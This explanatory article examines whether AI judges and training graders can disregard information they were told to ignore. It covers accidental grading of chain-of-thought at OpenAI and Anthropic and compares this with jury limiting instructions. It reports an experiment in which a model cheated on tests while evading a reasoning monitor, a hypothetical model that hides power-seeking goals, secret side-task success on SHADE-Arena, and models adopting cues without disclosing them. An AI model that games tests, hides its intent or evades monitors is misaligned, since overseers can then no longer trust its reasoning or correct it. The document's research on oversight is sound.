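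Whether models disclose a cue's influence also depends on how they receive the cue. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 open models with hints about what a user would prefer to hear. The models said less often that they were adapting to a preference when they had to infer it, or when it came from a tool instead of the user's message. They also adopted preferences without saying so more often when the preferences came from a tool, and changes to the prompt did not reliably close the gap. A judge might likewise be less likely to mention an earlier score found in a file than one stated in its prompt.

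Some judges admit being influenced. In the database example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, the judge that had seen the false note wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, then added, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Across that study, false notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it to match the note.

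Those percentages also include cases in which the judge did not admit deferring. In one, a judge confirmed that all 21 files had been moved, then failed the work over "debatable placements". An operator searching the explanations for references to the expert could catch the database case but would probably miss this one.

Explanations can therefore help identify some affected verdicts, but they can't show that the rest are unaffected. If a judge writes that it gave weight to an earlier score, the operator has good reason to discard the verdict and run the judge again without the score. If the explanation doesn't mention the score, the operator still has to compare verdicts with and without it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates that comparison. Its software proposes factors that might matter, varies them in the input, tests whether decisions change, and filters out factors the model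 openly cites. Across three decision tasks and seven models, it found influences the models' reasoning did not mention, including gender, race, Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing.

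## Training graders that saw the chain of thought

In training, a grader can receive the reasoning of the model it is grading. Developers generally want the reward to depend only on the model's answer or actions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their graders had accidentally received the reasoning.

### Why developers hide the reasoning

Reinforcement learning shapes a model's reasoning even when the grader never sees it, because reasoning that leads to good answers becomes more common. The reward then doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads. Once the grader can see the reasoning, the model can get a higher reward by writing reasoning that the grader likes.

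Suppose a model cheats on a programming task and admits it in its reasoning. If the grader marks the attempt down because of the admission, training makes such attempts rarer. The model might cheat less, as the developer wants, or it might keep cheating but stop writing about it, which also avoids the penalty if the grader can't spot the cheating in the code.

In research published in March 2025, OpenAI gave a reasoning model partly written software and told it to make all the tests pass, which the model sometimes did by subverting the tests. In one experiment, the researchers made the reward depend partly on the model's reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without triggering a monitor that read that reasoning. The researchers applied this pressure on purpose, and the model is now several generations old. The result shows that rewarding acceptable-looking reasoning can hide a model's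 intent, but it doesn't establish how little pressure is enough to cause this.

Hidden intent matters because developers rely on the chain of thought to find misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model is more monitorable if it writes down its intention to cheat.

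### OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI built a system to detect automatically when graders had accidentally received a model's chain of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL). When staff ran it on past training runs, they found that this had happened with some recent models. OpenAI reported the finding in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (May 2026). Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft and assessed the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026).

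The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts, although Redwood Research found it unclear whether that meant 1.5% of all the reinforcement learning or of only one portion. The review does not explain how the reasoning reached the graders.

It also doesn't establish whether OpenAI had told the graders to ignore the reasoning. If OpenAI hadn't, its comparison of rewards with and without the reasoning measured the effect of seeing it. If OpenAI had, the comparison may have measured the effect that remained despite the instruction. The incident is therefore evidence about what happens when a grader sees excluded material, but not about whether telling the grader to disregard it works.

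OpenAI's first piece of evidence was that access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the rewards. Graders often disagree a little for unrelated reasons, so as a baseline the researchers measured how often two versions of the grader agreed when neither could see the reasoning and their prompts differed slightly. A grader with access to the reasoning and one without it agreed about as often.

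The second was a monitorability score from an earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The evidence for Instant is stronger because a steady score during one training run cannot show what the score would have been without the exposure. OpenAI has released datasets and code for its monitorability tests, so outsiders can repeat part of this work, though some tests rely on private or restricted data.

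OpenAI also ran experiments to find out how much grading of the reasoning would change it. In all but one, the grading affected more samples than it had for any released model. The training was not enough to change the properties the researchers examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. Its remaining doubts were mainly about effects too rare or too specific for these measurements to detect.

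### A small average and a heavy penalty

In a hypothetical example, a grader scores attempts from 0 to 1 and ignores the reasoning, except that it subtracts 0.5 when the reasoning admits cheating. If this happens in 1% of attempts, access to the reasoning lowers the average reward by only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, even though each admission lowers that attempt's score by half the scale.

Training responds to the 0.5 and not to the 0.005. Common methods of reinforcement learning compare each attempt's reward with a baseline, such as the average reward for other attempts at the same task. They then adjust the model's weights in the direction

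g = E[(R − b) ∇log π(τ)]

Here R is the reward for an attempt τ, b is the baseline, and π(τ) is the probability that the model makes that attempt. The term ∇log π(τ) is the change in the weights that would make the attempt more likely, and E is the average over attempts. Because the probabilities of all attempts add up to one, ∇log π(τ) averages to zero. Subtracting the same amount from every reward therefore leaves g unchanged.

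Two graders can thus have the same average effect and teach completely different lessons:

| | 0.005 off every attempt | 0.5 off the 1% that admit cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average reward | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Cost of admitting, compared with the same attempt without the admission | 0 | 0.5 |
| Effect on training | None | Admissions become rarer |

When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard an earlier score, it stopped following the number but still marked the text down by a roughly constant amount. If a judge's scores were reported directly, they would be wrong by that amount. In a training grader, a constant penalty on every attempt would do no harm, but a much smaller average effect could if it depended on what the reasoning contained.

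A simplified model gives an idea of how the penalty builds up. Suppose the model cheats in 2% of attempts, admits it in half of those, and would earn the same reward for cheating either way if the grader could not see the reasoning. Let the probability of admitting, *p*, depend on a single adjustable number θ, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, the expected change in θ per attempt is

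Δθ = −α × 0.02 × 0.5 × *p*(1 − *p*)

If α is set at 0.01, an arbitrary choice, each attempt at first lowers θ by an average of only 0.000025. But after about 130,000 attempts, the model admits 10% of its cheating, down from 50%. If the grader saw the reasoning in only 1.5% of attempts, chosen at random, the same drop would take about 67 times as many attempts, or nearly nine million. In this calculation, showing the grader the reasoning less often slows the drop proportionally but does not prevent it.

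The pressure also weakens as admissions become rarer, because the grader has fewer left to penalise. Going from 10% to 1% takes about seven times as many attempts as going from 50% to 10%. A real model has billions of weights and many other pressures on its reasoning, so we can't use these figures to estimate how quickly GPT-5.4 Thinking might have changed. They only illustrate why the number of attempts matters as well as the size of the average effect.

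### What OpenAI's measurements could have missed

Redwood Research gave a similar hypothetical example with a more worrying admission. In 0.1% of the affected attempts, a model's reasoning mentions that it has power-seeking goals that its developers did not intend, and the grader marks down only those attempts. By the end of training, the model still has these goals but has learned not to mention them. The rest of its reasoning is unchanged, so the monitorability score stays the same.

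Such attempts would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 1.5 in 100,000. (Redwood's post gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.) OpenAI's staff told Redwood they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Those reasons may have been good, since people or monitoring software might well have noticed such statements in the attempts they checked.

Comparing the rewards would probably not have revealed the scenario. Redwood Research thought two graders without access to the reasoning could plausibly disagree on 3% of attempts just because their prompts differed. If so, the test could not rule out that access to the reasoning changed the reward in 1% of attempts, let alone 0.1%.

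Sorting the data by what the reasoning contained would help more than collecting more of it. Suppose researchers use the invented grader to score 10,000 attempts with and without the reasoning, and random variation gives the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.3/√10,000 = 0.003, so an average effect of 0.005 is less than two standard errors from zero and could easily be chance. Among the 100 attempts whose reasoning includes an admission of cheating, the standard error is 0.03 and the effect is 0.5, which is unmistakable.

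That approach works only if researchers know what to look for and have enough examples of it. If only 0.1% of attempts contain the relevant statement, 10,000 attempts will include about ten. If the model has already learned to leave it out, there may be none. Researchers would then need attempts from before the exposure or examples they wrote themselves.

Redwood Research also considered a broader influence, in which the reasoning shifts the grader's score by one point out of ten in 1% of attempts. It expected this to show up in the monitorability score if the effect was large enough to be dangerous. The narrow penalty is harder to detect because it can remove one kind of statement without affecting anything else.

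The other uncertainty is the scale of training. Redwood's rough guess was that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed its verdict in 1% of those cases, the changed verdicts would cover 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thought even that could be more reinforcement learning than was used in almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines. OpenAI knows the real scale but treats it as commercially sensitive.

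Redwood's comparison assumes, like the simplified model above, that weak pressure over many attempts has about the same effect as strong pressure over proportionally fewer attempts. This holds for basic methods with small learning rates, and Redwood knew of no strong evidence against it. Redwood added that leading AI companies probably know much more about this than outsiders do.

OpenAI's experiments with larger numbers of affected samples partly address the worry about scale. They are good evidence for the properties OpenAI measured, but a model might learn to leave out a rare admission faster or slower than it learns to sound confident. Redwood Research suggested repeating the experiments with properties closer to those it was worried about.

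Redwood estimated, as a judgment and not a calculation, a chance of about 3% that the exposure had taught the models to suppress such statements. It could therefore accept OpenAI's conclusion and still regard the evidence as incomplete. Even if the models had learned this, Redwood expected their reasoning to reveal most attempts at damaging actions about as well as before. The main loss would be evidence that a model had unintended goals, and later models trained on its output might learn the same suppression.

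The evidence is also more convincing to readers who trust OpenAI, because several of the company's claims rest on information it did not publish. OpenAI did add answers to Redwood Research's most important questions before publication. Redwood found the case reasonable if the missing information was favourable, but not at all convincing to a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

### Anthropic's incidents

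Anthropic's error with Claude Mythos Preview affected a larger share of training. Reward code could see the reasoning in 8% of episodes. These all came from operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments, so the share within those areas must have been higher than 8%. Anthropic reported that the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

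In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which score a response by how much people or other models would be expected to prefer it. Anthropic's description of the error does not mention an instruction to ignore the reasoning. Such an instruction might not have been possible, because ordinary reward code cannot follow one and preference models typically learn what to favour from examples, not written rules.

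Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it plausible that the error had affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret task alongside its stated one, Mythos Preview succeeded without detection 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error may explain part of the increase, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, and Opus 4.6 had been trained with the same error. No version of Mythos Preview trained without the error is available for comparison.

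In a second test, Mythos Preview did just as well on mathematics problems when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so the reasoning did not seem to depend on a hidden code in the wording. The test doesn't rule out that training had removed certain admissions, since a paraphrase cannot restore something the model never wrote.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes two earlier incidents of this kind at Anthropic. One was a separate technical error in Opus 4.6 that affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. The other involved Claude Opus 4 and seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether to keep reasoning out of the reward.

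Redwood Research argued that a simple audit would probably have caught the largest incident. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 grader inputs has a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92^100) of including at least one faulty case. A reviewer would still need to know that the reasoning wasn't supposed to be there. The same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of including a case from the earlier Opus 4.6 error, so Redwood suggested checking influential parts of training, such as the end, more closely.

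Redwood also proposed changing the reasoning in random attempts while leaving everything else alone, then checking whether the reward changes. This tests for an exposure effect, and software can run the test on far more attempts than a person could read. Redwood estimated that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that one person could have set up a fairly reliable process for catching such faults in a couple of weeks. It acknowledged that it was speculating about how Anthropic's teams work.

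The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI disclosed its own error soon afterwards. Even close outside observers could not tell that the graders had seen the reasoning, and OpenAI found out only after building software to look for it.

### Other pressures on the reasoning

A model's reasoning may not be candid even if graders never see it. Developers often train new models on transcripts from older ones, so a new model can inherit habits formed under different rules. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview's early training used transcripts from previous models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

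Rewards for the visible answer can also affect the reasoning. If training teaches a model not to admit something in its answers, the model may stop writing it in its chain of thought. Redwood Research thought that this effect and the inheritance from older models could easily matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental chain-of-thought grading.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood made a similar guess about Anthropic. He thought its models wrote down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because of training, but that the accidental exposures were not the main cause. He also thought Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer, which graders are supposed to see, and don't distinguish strongly between the answer and the chain of thought. If he is right, grading the answers puts pressure on the chain of thought even when the software hides it from graders as intended.

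### Current rules for training

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists one exception, besides the technical error, to its practice of not training against monitors that read the chain of thought. Filters with access to the reasoning selected some of the earlier models' transcripts for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. This selection could teach the model to favor certain kinds of reasoning without any reinforcement learning.

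In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a leading model. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and its guidelines as a first version. The guidelines included a rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

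The rule is to keep the reasoning out of the grader's context, so it doesn't depend on the grader disregarding what it has read. It still depends on the surrounding software, which is where Anthropic's technical error occurred. By November, OpenAI was also describing checks on monitorability during training and before deployment, which might reveal some kinds of damage if the separation failed.

Outside assessors will examine some of these claims. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months to assess whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo is due to receive access to training checkpoints, relevant training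 data and records of interventions in training. It could use these to look for narrow effects that an average reward or a single monitorability score would miss. Apollo plans to publish its findings on training incentives, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

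## Limiting instructions and what jurors do with them

OpenAI's rule keeps a model's reasoning out of the grader's context, and courts mostly protect jurors from inadmissible evidence in the same way. The judge rules on the evidence first, and the jury never hears what the judge excludes. This fails when a witness says something inadmissible before anyone can object. It also fails when the law lets jurors use evidence for one purpose but not another, because they then have to hear it.

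When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge can give an instruction to disregard, also called a curative instruction, which tells them to give it no weight. If evidence is admissible only for one purpose or against one party, the judge can give a limiting instruction, which tells jurors to use it only in that way. Rule 105 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence requires the court to give a limiting instruction for such evidence if a party asks for one in time.

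Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, gives the example of a driver who had been warned about her speed. If she is later sued, jurors may use the warning as evidence that she knew about the problem, but not as evidence that she was driving too fast. An AI judge with a reference answer similarly has to use it for one question and ignore it for another.

### The presumption and its exceptions

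US courts presume that jurors follow both kinds of instruction. *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, a Stetson University teaching article adapted from an advocate's brief, traces the presumption to an 1880 Supreme Court decision. The Court refused to assume that jurors were too ignorant to understand an instruction or too careless of their duty to follow it.

In *Greer v. Miller* (1987), the Supreme Court said that courts normally presume a jury will follow an instruction to disregard evidence. The presumption fails only if there is an "overwhelming probability" that the jury could not follow the instruction and a strong likelihood that the evidence would be "devastating" to the defendant, and few cases meet both conditions.

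The Supreme Court has decided in advance that an instruction is not enough for some confessions. In *Jackson v. Denno* (1964), it held that courts cannot trust a jury to ignore a confession that turns out to be involuntary. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), it reached a similar conclusion about joint trials in which one defendant has told the police that both committed the crime but does not testify. The confession is admissible against the defendant who made it but not against the other, who has a right under the Constitution's Confrontation Clause to cross-examine the accuser but no chance to do so.

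The Court held in *Bruton* that a limiting instruction could not solve this problem, because the risk that jurors "will not, or cannot, follow instructions" was too great and the consequences for the defendant were too serious. Prosecutors who wanted joint trials then had a reason to edit confessions, and the outcomes of later cases depended on how thoroughly they had edited them.

| Case | What the jury hears | Is an instruction enough? |
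|---|---|---|
| *Bruton v. United States* (1968) | A co-defendant's confession that names the defendant | No |
| *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987) | A confession edited to remove every reference to the defendant | Yes |
| *Gray v. Maryland* (1998) | A confession with obvious gaps that point directly to the defendant | No |
| *Samia v. United States* (2023) | A confession that calls the defendant the "other person" | Yes |

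The confession in *Richardson* incriminated the defendant only when jurors combined it with other evidence. In *Gray*, the Court held that some obvious redactions can be directly accusatory even if they never name the defendant, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*.

In *Samia v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on historical practice, its own precedents and the general presumption that jurors follow instructions. The vote was 6 to 3 (SCOTUSblog, *Samia v. United States*). The majority treated *Bruton* as a narrow exception (The Federal Docket, *Samia v. United States*). Hyde (2023), in *Case Summaries*, summarizes the decision as requiring that the edited confession not directly identify the other defendant and that the judge tell jurors to consider it only against the person who confessed.

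When a confession mentions an "other person", jurors who see two people on trial may easily guess who that is. Harrington and Stillwell's mock trials used such confessions.

Maine relies less on jurors to follow limiting instructions. *Rule 105* of the Maine Rules of Evidence begins with the same sentence as the federal rule but adds a restriction for criminal jury trials. Evidence that is inadmissible against one defendant cannot be admitted against the others, even with a limiting instruction, unless every reference to that defendant has been effectively deleted.

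*Jury's Ability to Disregard Evidence* reports that the committee behind federal Rule 105 rejected, in its note on the rule, any implication that limiting instructions are enough "in all situations". A judge who thinks an instruction will fail can declare a mistrial, and a new jury can then hear the case without the excluded evidence. This is the closest a court can get to the unexposed baseline, although the new jurors are different people. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O’Hara (2024) describe courts as extremely reluctant to use such a costly remedy. They list appeals that failed in six states in 2023 alone because the courts accepted an instruction to disregard as sufficient.

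A judge who decides a case without a jury often has to rule on evidence and then ignore whatever they exclude. In *Harris v. Rivera* (1981), the Supreme Court presumed that judges disregard inadmissible evidence when they reach a decision.

### Judges who doubted the presumption

Some of the best-known criticism of these instructions comes from judges. In 1932, the federal appeals judge Learned Hand wrote that a limiting instruction required a "mental gymnastic" beyond the powers of jurors and of everyone else. The Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that all practising lawyers knew the presumption that such instructions work to be "unmitigated fiction". Another appeals judge, Jerome Frank, called it a "judicial lie".

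Jackson had nevertheless relied on instructions a year earlier, in *Michelson v. United States*. The prosecutor had asked the defendant's character witnesses whether they had heard about an old arrest, and they had not. The trial judge told jurors not to assume the arrest had happened and to consider the question only when weighing the witnesses' testimony. Writing for the majority, Jackson conceded that jurors probably found such instructions "almost unintelligible", but he accepted their use.

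Sklansky goes further and argues that the instructions were incoherent. If jurors could not assume that there had been an arrest, they could infer nothing about a witness from the witness's failure to hear about it. He thinks general cynicism about instructions helps courts tolerate bad ones, because an incoherent instruction seems no worse than any other if none work.

Courts presume that jurors follow instructions to disregard evidence, but they sometimes assume the opposite when it supports the same result. John Antonio Poole appealed in Michigan because his lawyer had not objected to a hearsay statement implicating him. The appeals court excused the lawyer, reasoning that an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it. If the trial judge had given that instruction, Poole would have had to overcome the presumption that the jury followed it.

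### Experiments with mock jurors

Psychologists have tested these instructions on mock jurors, who usually read, hear or watch a fictional trial and then give a verdict. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it supported, and telling jurors to ignore it still left a small but consistent effect.

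For evidence that favoured the prosecution, the remaining effect was smaller when the judge explained that the evidence was unreliable, was hearsay or had no bearing on the case than when the judge gave no reason or said that the evidence had been obtained illegally. Effects were also smaller when the judge repeated the point in general terms at the end of the trial. Deliberation may also have reduced the effect, but only four tests measured verdicts after jurors had deliberated. The studies also differed in other ways, so the smaller effects may not be due to the judge's reason or reminder.

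Kassin and Sommers (1997), in *Inadmissible testimony, instructions to disregard, and the jury*, directly tested whether the reason for excluding evidence affects how well mock jurors disregard it. The judge excluded a wiretap recording either because it was unreliable or because the police had obtained it illegally. Jurors followed the instruction when told the recording was unreliable, but did so less consistently when told it was illegal. The study had only 81 jurors spread across its conditions, so a few votes could change a conviction rate considerably, but the result fits the pattern that Steblay and colleagues found across studies.

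Ignoring an unreliable recording makes a verdict more accurate, while ignoring a reliable but illegal one protects a legal right but makes the verdict somewhat less accurate. The jurors seem to have found it easier, or more reasonable, to follow the rule that made their verdict more accurate.

A confession can still influence jurors who have reason to doubt it. A 2024 meta-analysis of 83 samples, totaling 24,860 participants, found that uncoerced confessions raised convictions by 0.70 standard deviations and coerced confessions raised them by 0.34, about half as much.

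Jury instructions reduced convictions in cases with coerced confessions but not in cases with voluntary ones, which suggests that the instructions helped jurors tell the two apart. Not all of the instructions told jurors to disregard the confession, so the result supports warning jurors about coercion more than it supports telling them to forget a confession. Even a confession that jurors had reason to distrust made them more likely to convict, which gives some support to *Jackson v. Denno*.

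### Sklansky's reply to the sceptics

Sklansky thinks scholars have read this research too pessimistically. He lists 33 published studies in which instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and occasionally backfired. Several experiments each produced both success and failure, depending on the circumstances.

| Excluded evidence | Jurors followed the instruction | Jurors followed it less or not at all |
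|---|---|---|
| Evidence for either side (1981) | When it helped the prosecution | When it helped the defence |
| Police testimony (1994) | When they deliberated | When they decided alone |
| Previous conviction (1995) | When the judge gave no legal explanation | When the judge gave one |
| Wiretap (1995) | When the charge was serious | When the charge was less serious |
| Inadmissible evidence (1997) | When they had reason to suspect the motive for introducing it | When they had no such reason |
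| Police testimony (2008) | When the instruction was elaborate | When the instruction was minimal |

The third row shows that giving a reason does not always help, since jurors in the same experiment disregarded hearsay with or without an explanation. Researchers have rarely reproduced these particular results, so the table is better evidence that compliance varies than of why it varies.

Later scholars have also misreported some of the favourable results. Researchers at the London School of Economics found in 1973 that a previous conviction for a similar offence made mock jurors more likely to convict, but that an instruction to disregard it removed the effect completely. This was true in both of their fictional cases, one about rape and one about theft. Some later papers report that the instruction worked in only one case, and others that it did not work at all.

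Sklansky also objects to how some experiments measure success. They compare jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who heard neither, or S(x,t,i) with S(x) in the notation used earlier for AI judges. This comparison shows how far jurors ended up from the unexposed baseline, but not whether the instruction helped, because nobody measured S(x,t), the verdicts of jurors who heard the evidence without an instruction. An instruction that removed 80% of the evidence's effect could still look like a failure.

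Weak instructions can also make jurors look less capable than they are. In one study, mock jurors in a bank robbery case were told to use the defendant's record only "to the extent it helps in determining the identity" of the robber. A juror who obeyed could still reason that a convicted criminal was more likely to be the robber, which is the inference the law is meant to prevent. Other researchers treated a statistically insignificant difference as proof that the instruction had no effect, though their samples may have been too small to detect one.

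Most of the studies also had jurors decide alone. When jurors deliberate, they have to give reasons to one another, and researchers have observed them reminding each other to ignore inadmissible evidence. In one experiment, instructions changed the verdicts of deliberating jurors but not their private beliefs or preferences. That result can be legally acceptable, because a juror who still believes the defendant is guilty can recognise that the admissible evidence does not prove it.

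Finally, Sklansky suspects that journals have published too few of the studies in which instructions worked, since most researchers in the field set out to demonstrate bias. This is plausible, but he cannot estimate how much it has distorted the results. He concludes that instructions work imperfectly, and better in some conditions than in others. That is compatible with Steblay and colleagues' findings, because an instruction can reduce an effect without eliminating it.

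Sklansky's own reading of the studies is much less favourable to one common limiting instruction. When a defendant testifies, a judge may let jurors use his previous convictions to assess whether he is telling the truth, but not whether he committed the crime. In the studies, this instruction generally had no effect or backfired. Sklansky blames the rule, since most convictions are weak evidence of whether a guilty person would lie in court but may be some evidence of whether he is guilty.

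### A test of four remedies combined

Sandberg and colleagues tried to improve on the standard instruction in four ways. Jurors promised at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence, and gave advice on how future jurors could do so. The judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible. The defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had introduced it because its case was weak.

Participants read about a fatal shooting in a bar, in which the defendant claimed self-defence. The inadmissible evidence was an old conviction. In the first study, the researchers divided 322 people among all 16 combinations of the four remedies. Of the 15 effects tested, only the interaction between all four remedies was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The researchers concluded that the remedies worked best together, and reported that the chance of a not-guilty vote rose from 48% with none to 60% with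 all four.

The interaction is weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers coded each remedy as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and the interaction is the product of the four numbers. The product is +1 for jurors who received none, two or all four of the remedies, and −1 for jurors who received one or three. The test therefore compares even numbers of remedies with odd numbers, which groups jurors who received all four with jurors who received none. Also, even if none of the remedies had any effect, the chance that at least one of 15 independent tests would be significant at the 5% level would be about 54% (1 − 0.95^15).

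The second study was easier to interpret. It assigned 624 new participants to four groups.

| What jurors received | Jurors | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| No inadmissible evidence | 161 | 43.5% |
| Evidence, no objection | 152 | 44.7% |
| Evidence and the standard instruction | 155 | 46.5% |
| Evidence, the instruction and all four remedies | 156 | 37.2% |

The evidence itself raised the conviction rate by only 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +12. The study found no clear effect for the standard instruction to remove, so it could not show whether the instruction worked. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still describe their result as further evidence that such instructions fail to protect defendants.

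The four remedies lowered the conviction rate by 9.3 percentage points compared with the standard instruction. The difference was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but not in a two-tailed test (p = 0.098). Jurors given the standard instruction convicted at 1.25 times the rate of jurors given the remedies. The paper says they were 1.47 times more likely to convict, but that figure is the ratio of the odds.

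Jurors who received all four remedies also convicted less often than jurors who never heard the evidence, by 6.3 points. The difference could be due to chance, or the remedies could have made jurors more lenient in general, especially since one was a defence argument that the prosecution's case was weak. To find out, the researchers would have needed a group that received as much of the package as possible without hearing about the conviction, as in Kapetanovic and colleagues' test of GPT-4.1.

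The study is also limited because participants spent an average of about eight minutes on it, did not deliberate, and were given no attention checks. Real jurors might respond more strongly to both the evidence and the remedies.

### Why an instruction might fail or backfire

In the 1950s, the University of Chicago's jury project ran a mock trial about a car accident. Jurors who learned that the defendant had insurance awarded more in damages if the judge told them to disregard the insurance than if nobody objected.

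One explanation is ironic process theory, which Ramnauth and Scassellati tested on language models. A person who tries to suppress a thought has to keep checking for it, and when the mind is busy this checking can bring the thought back. Jurors' minds are often busy, since they have to follow the evidence, the arguments and the judge's other instructions. The other explanation is reactance, the tendency to resist a loss of freedom. A juror may give evidence more weight because the judge has forbidden its use, particularly if the judge is emphatic.

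Sklansky agrees that people cannot forget on command, but notes that judges rarely ask them to. Disregarding evidence means leaving it out of a decision, which judges do whenever a legal rule makes a fact irrelevant. It is also hard to tell a backfire effect from a reaction to a bad instruction. In one experiment where a strong admonition backfired, the judge excluded a police officer's testimony because the officer's stakeout "did not legally extend" to what he had seen. Jurors may have ignored that ruling because it made no sense.

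Another account is the story model, in which jurors combine evidence into a narrative of what happened, and that narrative affects how they interpret everything else. By the time a judge tells them to disregard a statement, it may already have changed how they understood other witnesses. A language model has a related problem when an instruction comes last. But jurors can revise their stories as a trial goes on, and Sklansky sees no reason to assume that they can add evidence but never remove it.

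Many of the results fit a simpler explanation, that jurors comply selectively because they want to reach the right verdict. On this account, they follow an instruction when they agree that the evidence is unreliable, and resist it when they think the evidence is true and important. This would explain the wiretap result. It would also explain why the jurors in the 1981 study ignored evidence against a defendant but not evidence in his favour, if they thought it worse to convict an innocent person than to break a rule.

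The political scientist Jonathan Casper studied cases in which people sued the police over illegal searches. The legality of a search doesn't depend on what it finds. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), jurors awarded punitive damages 52% of the time when they knew that the search had uncovered wrongdoing, and more than 65% of the time when it had found nothing or they did not know the outcome. An instruction to ignore the outcome did not prevent this difference. The verdicts alone don't show whether jurors were unable to ignore the outcome or unwilling to reward someone who had done wrong.

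The right remedy depends on whether jurors are unwilling or unable to disregard the evidence. A clearer explanation might persuade an unwilling juror, but it would do little for one who was trying and failing.

### What a juror's assurance is worth

In *Michelson*, the trial judge asked the jurors whether they could decide the case fairly despite the question about the arrest, then said, "You would? All right." He could learn from that exchange that the jurors were willing, or at least unwilling to say otherwise in open court, but not what their verdict would have been if they had not heard the question.

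Sincere jurors can also correct too much. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence* describes jurors who tried so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they favored the defendant. Those jurors could honestly say they had not held the evidence against him, yet it still affected their judgment. Several of Jhang's models also overcorrected past their baselines.

Asking jurors for a promise does not seem to solve the problem by itself. In the first of Sandberg and colleagues' studies, jurors who promised to disregard inadmissible evidence were not significantly less likely to convict than jurors who made no promise (p = 0.354). A larger study might detect a small benefit, but if every juror promises, a court cannot use the promise to identify those who break it.

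What jurors say in deliberation is better evidence, but like an AI judge's explanation, it may not show what influenced the decision. A juror can leave a piece of evidence out of the discussion and still vote because of it. One research team, whose mock juries appeared to follow instructions, also cautioned that jurors might be "abnormally well-behaved" while social scientists were observing them.

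Researchers who watched recordings of 50 real civil juries deliberating in Arizona found that instructions to disregard or limit the use of insurance evidence seemed only partly effective. But jurors often speculated about insurance even when nobody had mentioned it at trial. So a jury that discusses insurance has not necessarily disobeyed an instruction, and excluding the evidence does not guarantee that jurors will ignore the subject.

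### Whether judges do better

Legal training and experience might make judges better than jurors at ignoring inadmissible information. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested this in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005) by asking sitting judges to decide hypothetical cases with or without it.

The judges struggled to ignore several kinds of information, including settlement demands, conversations protected by attorney-client privilege, and the sexual history of an alleged rape victim. The information influenced them even when they had ruled it inadmissible themselves. These results are evidence against the presumption in *Harris v. Rivera*, at least as a description of what judges can do.

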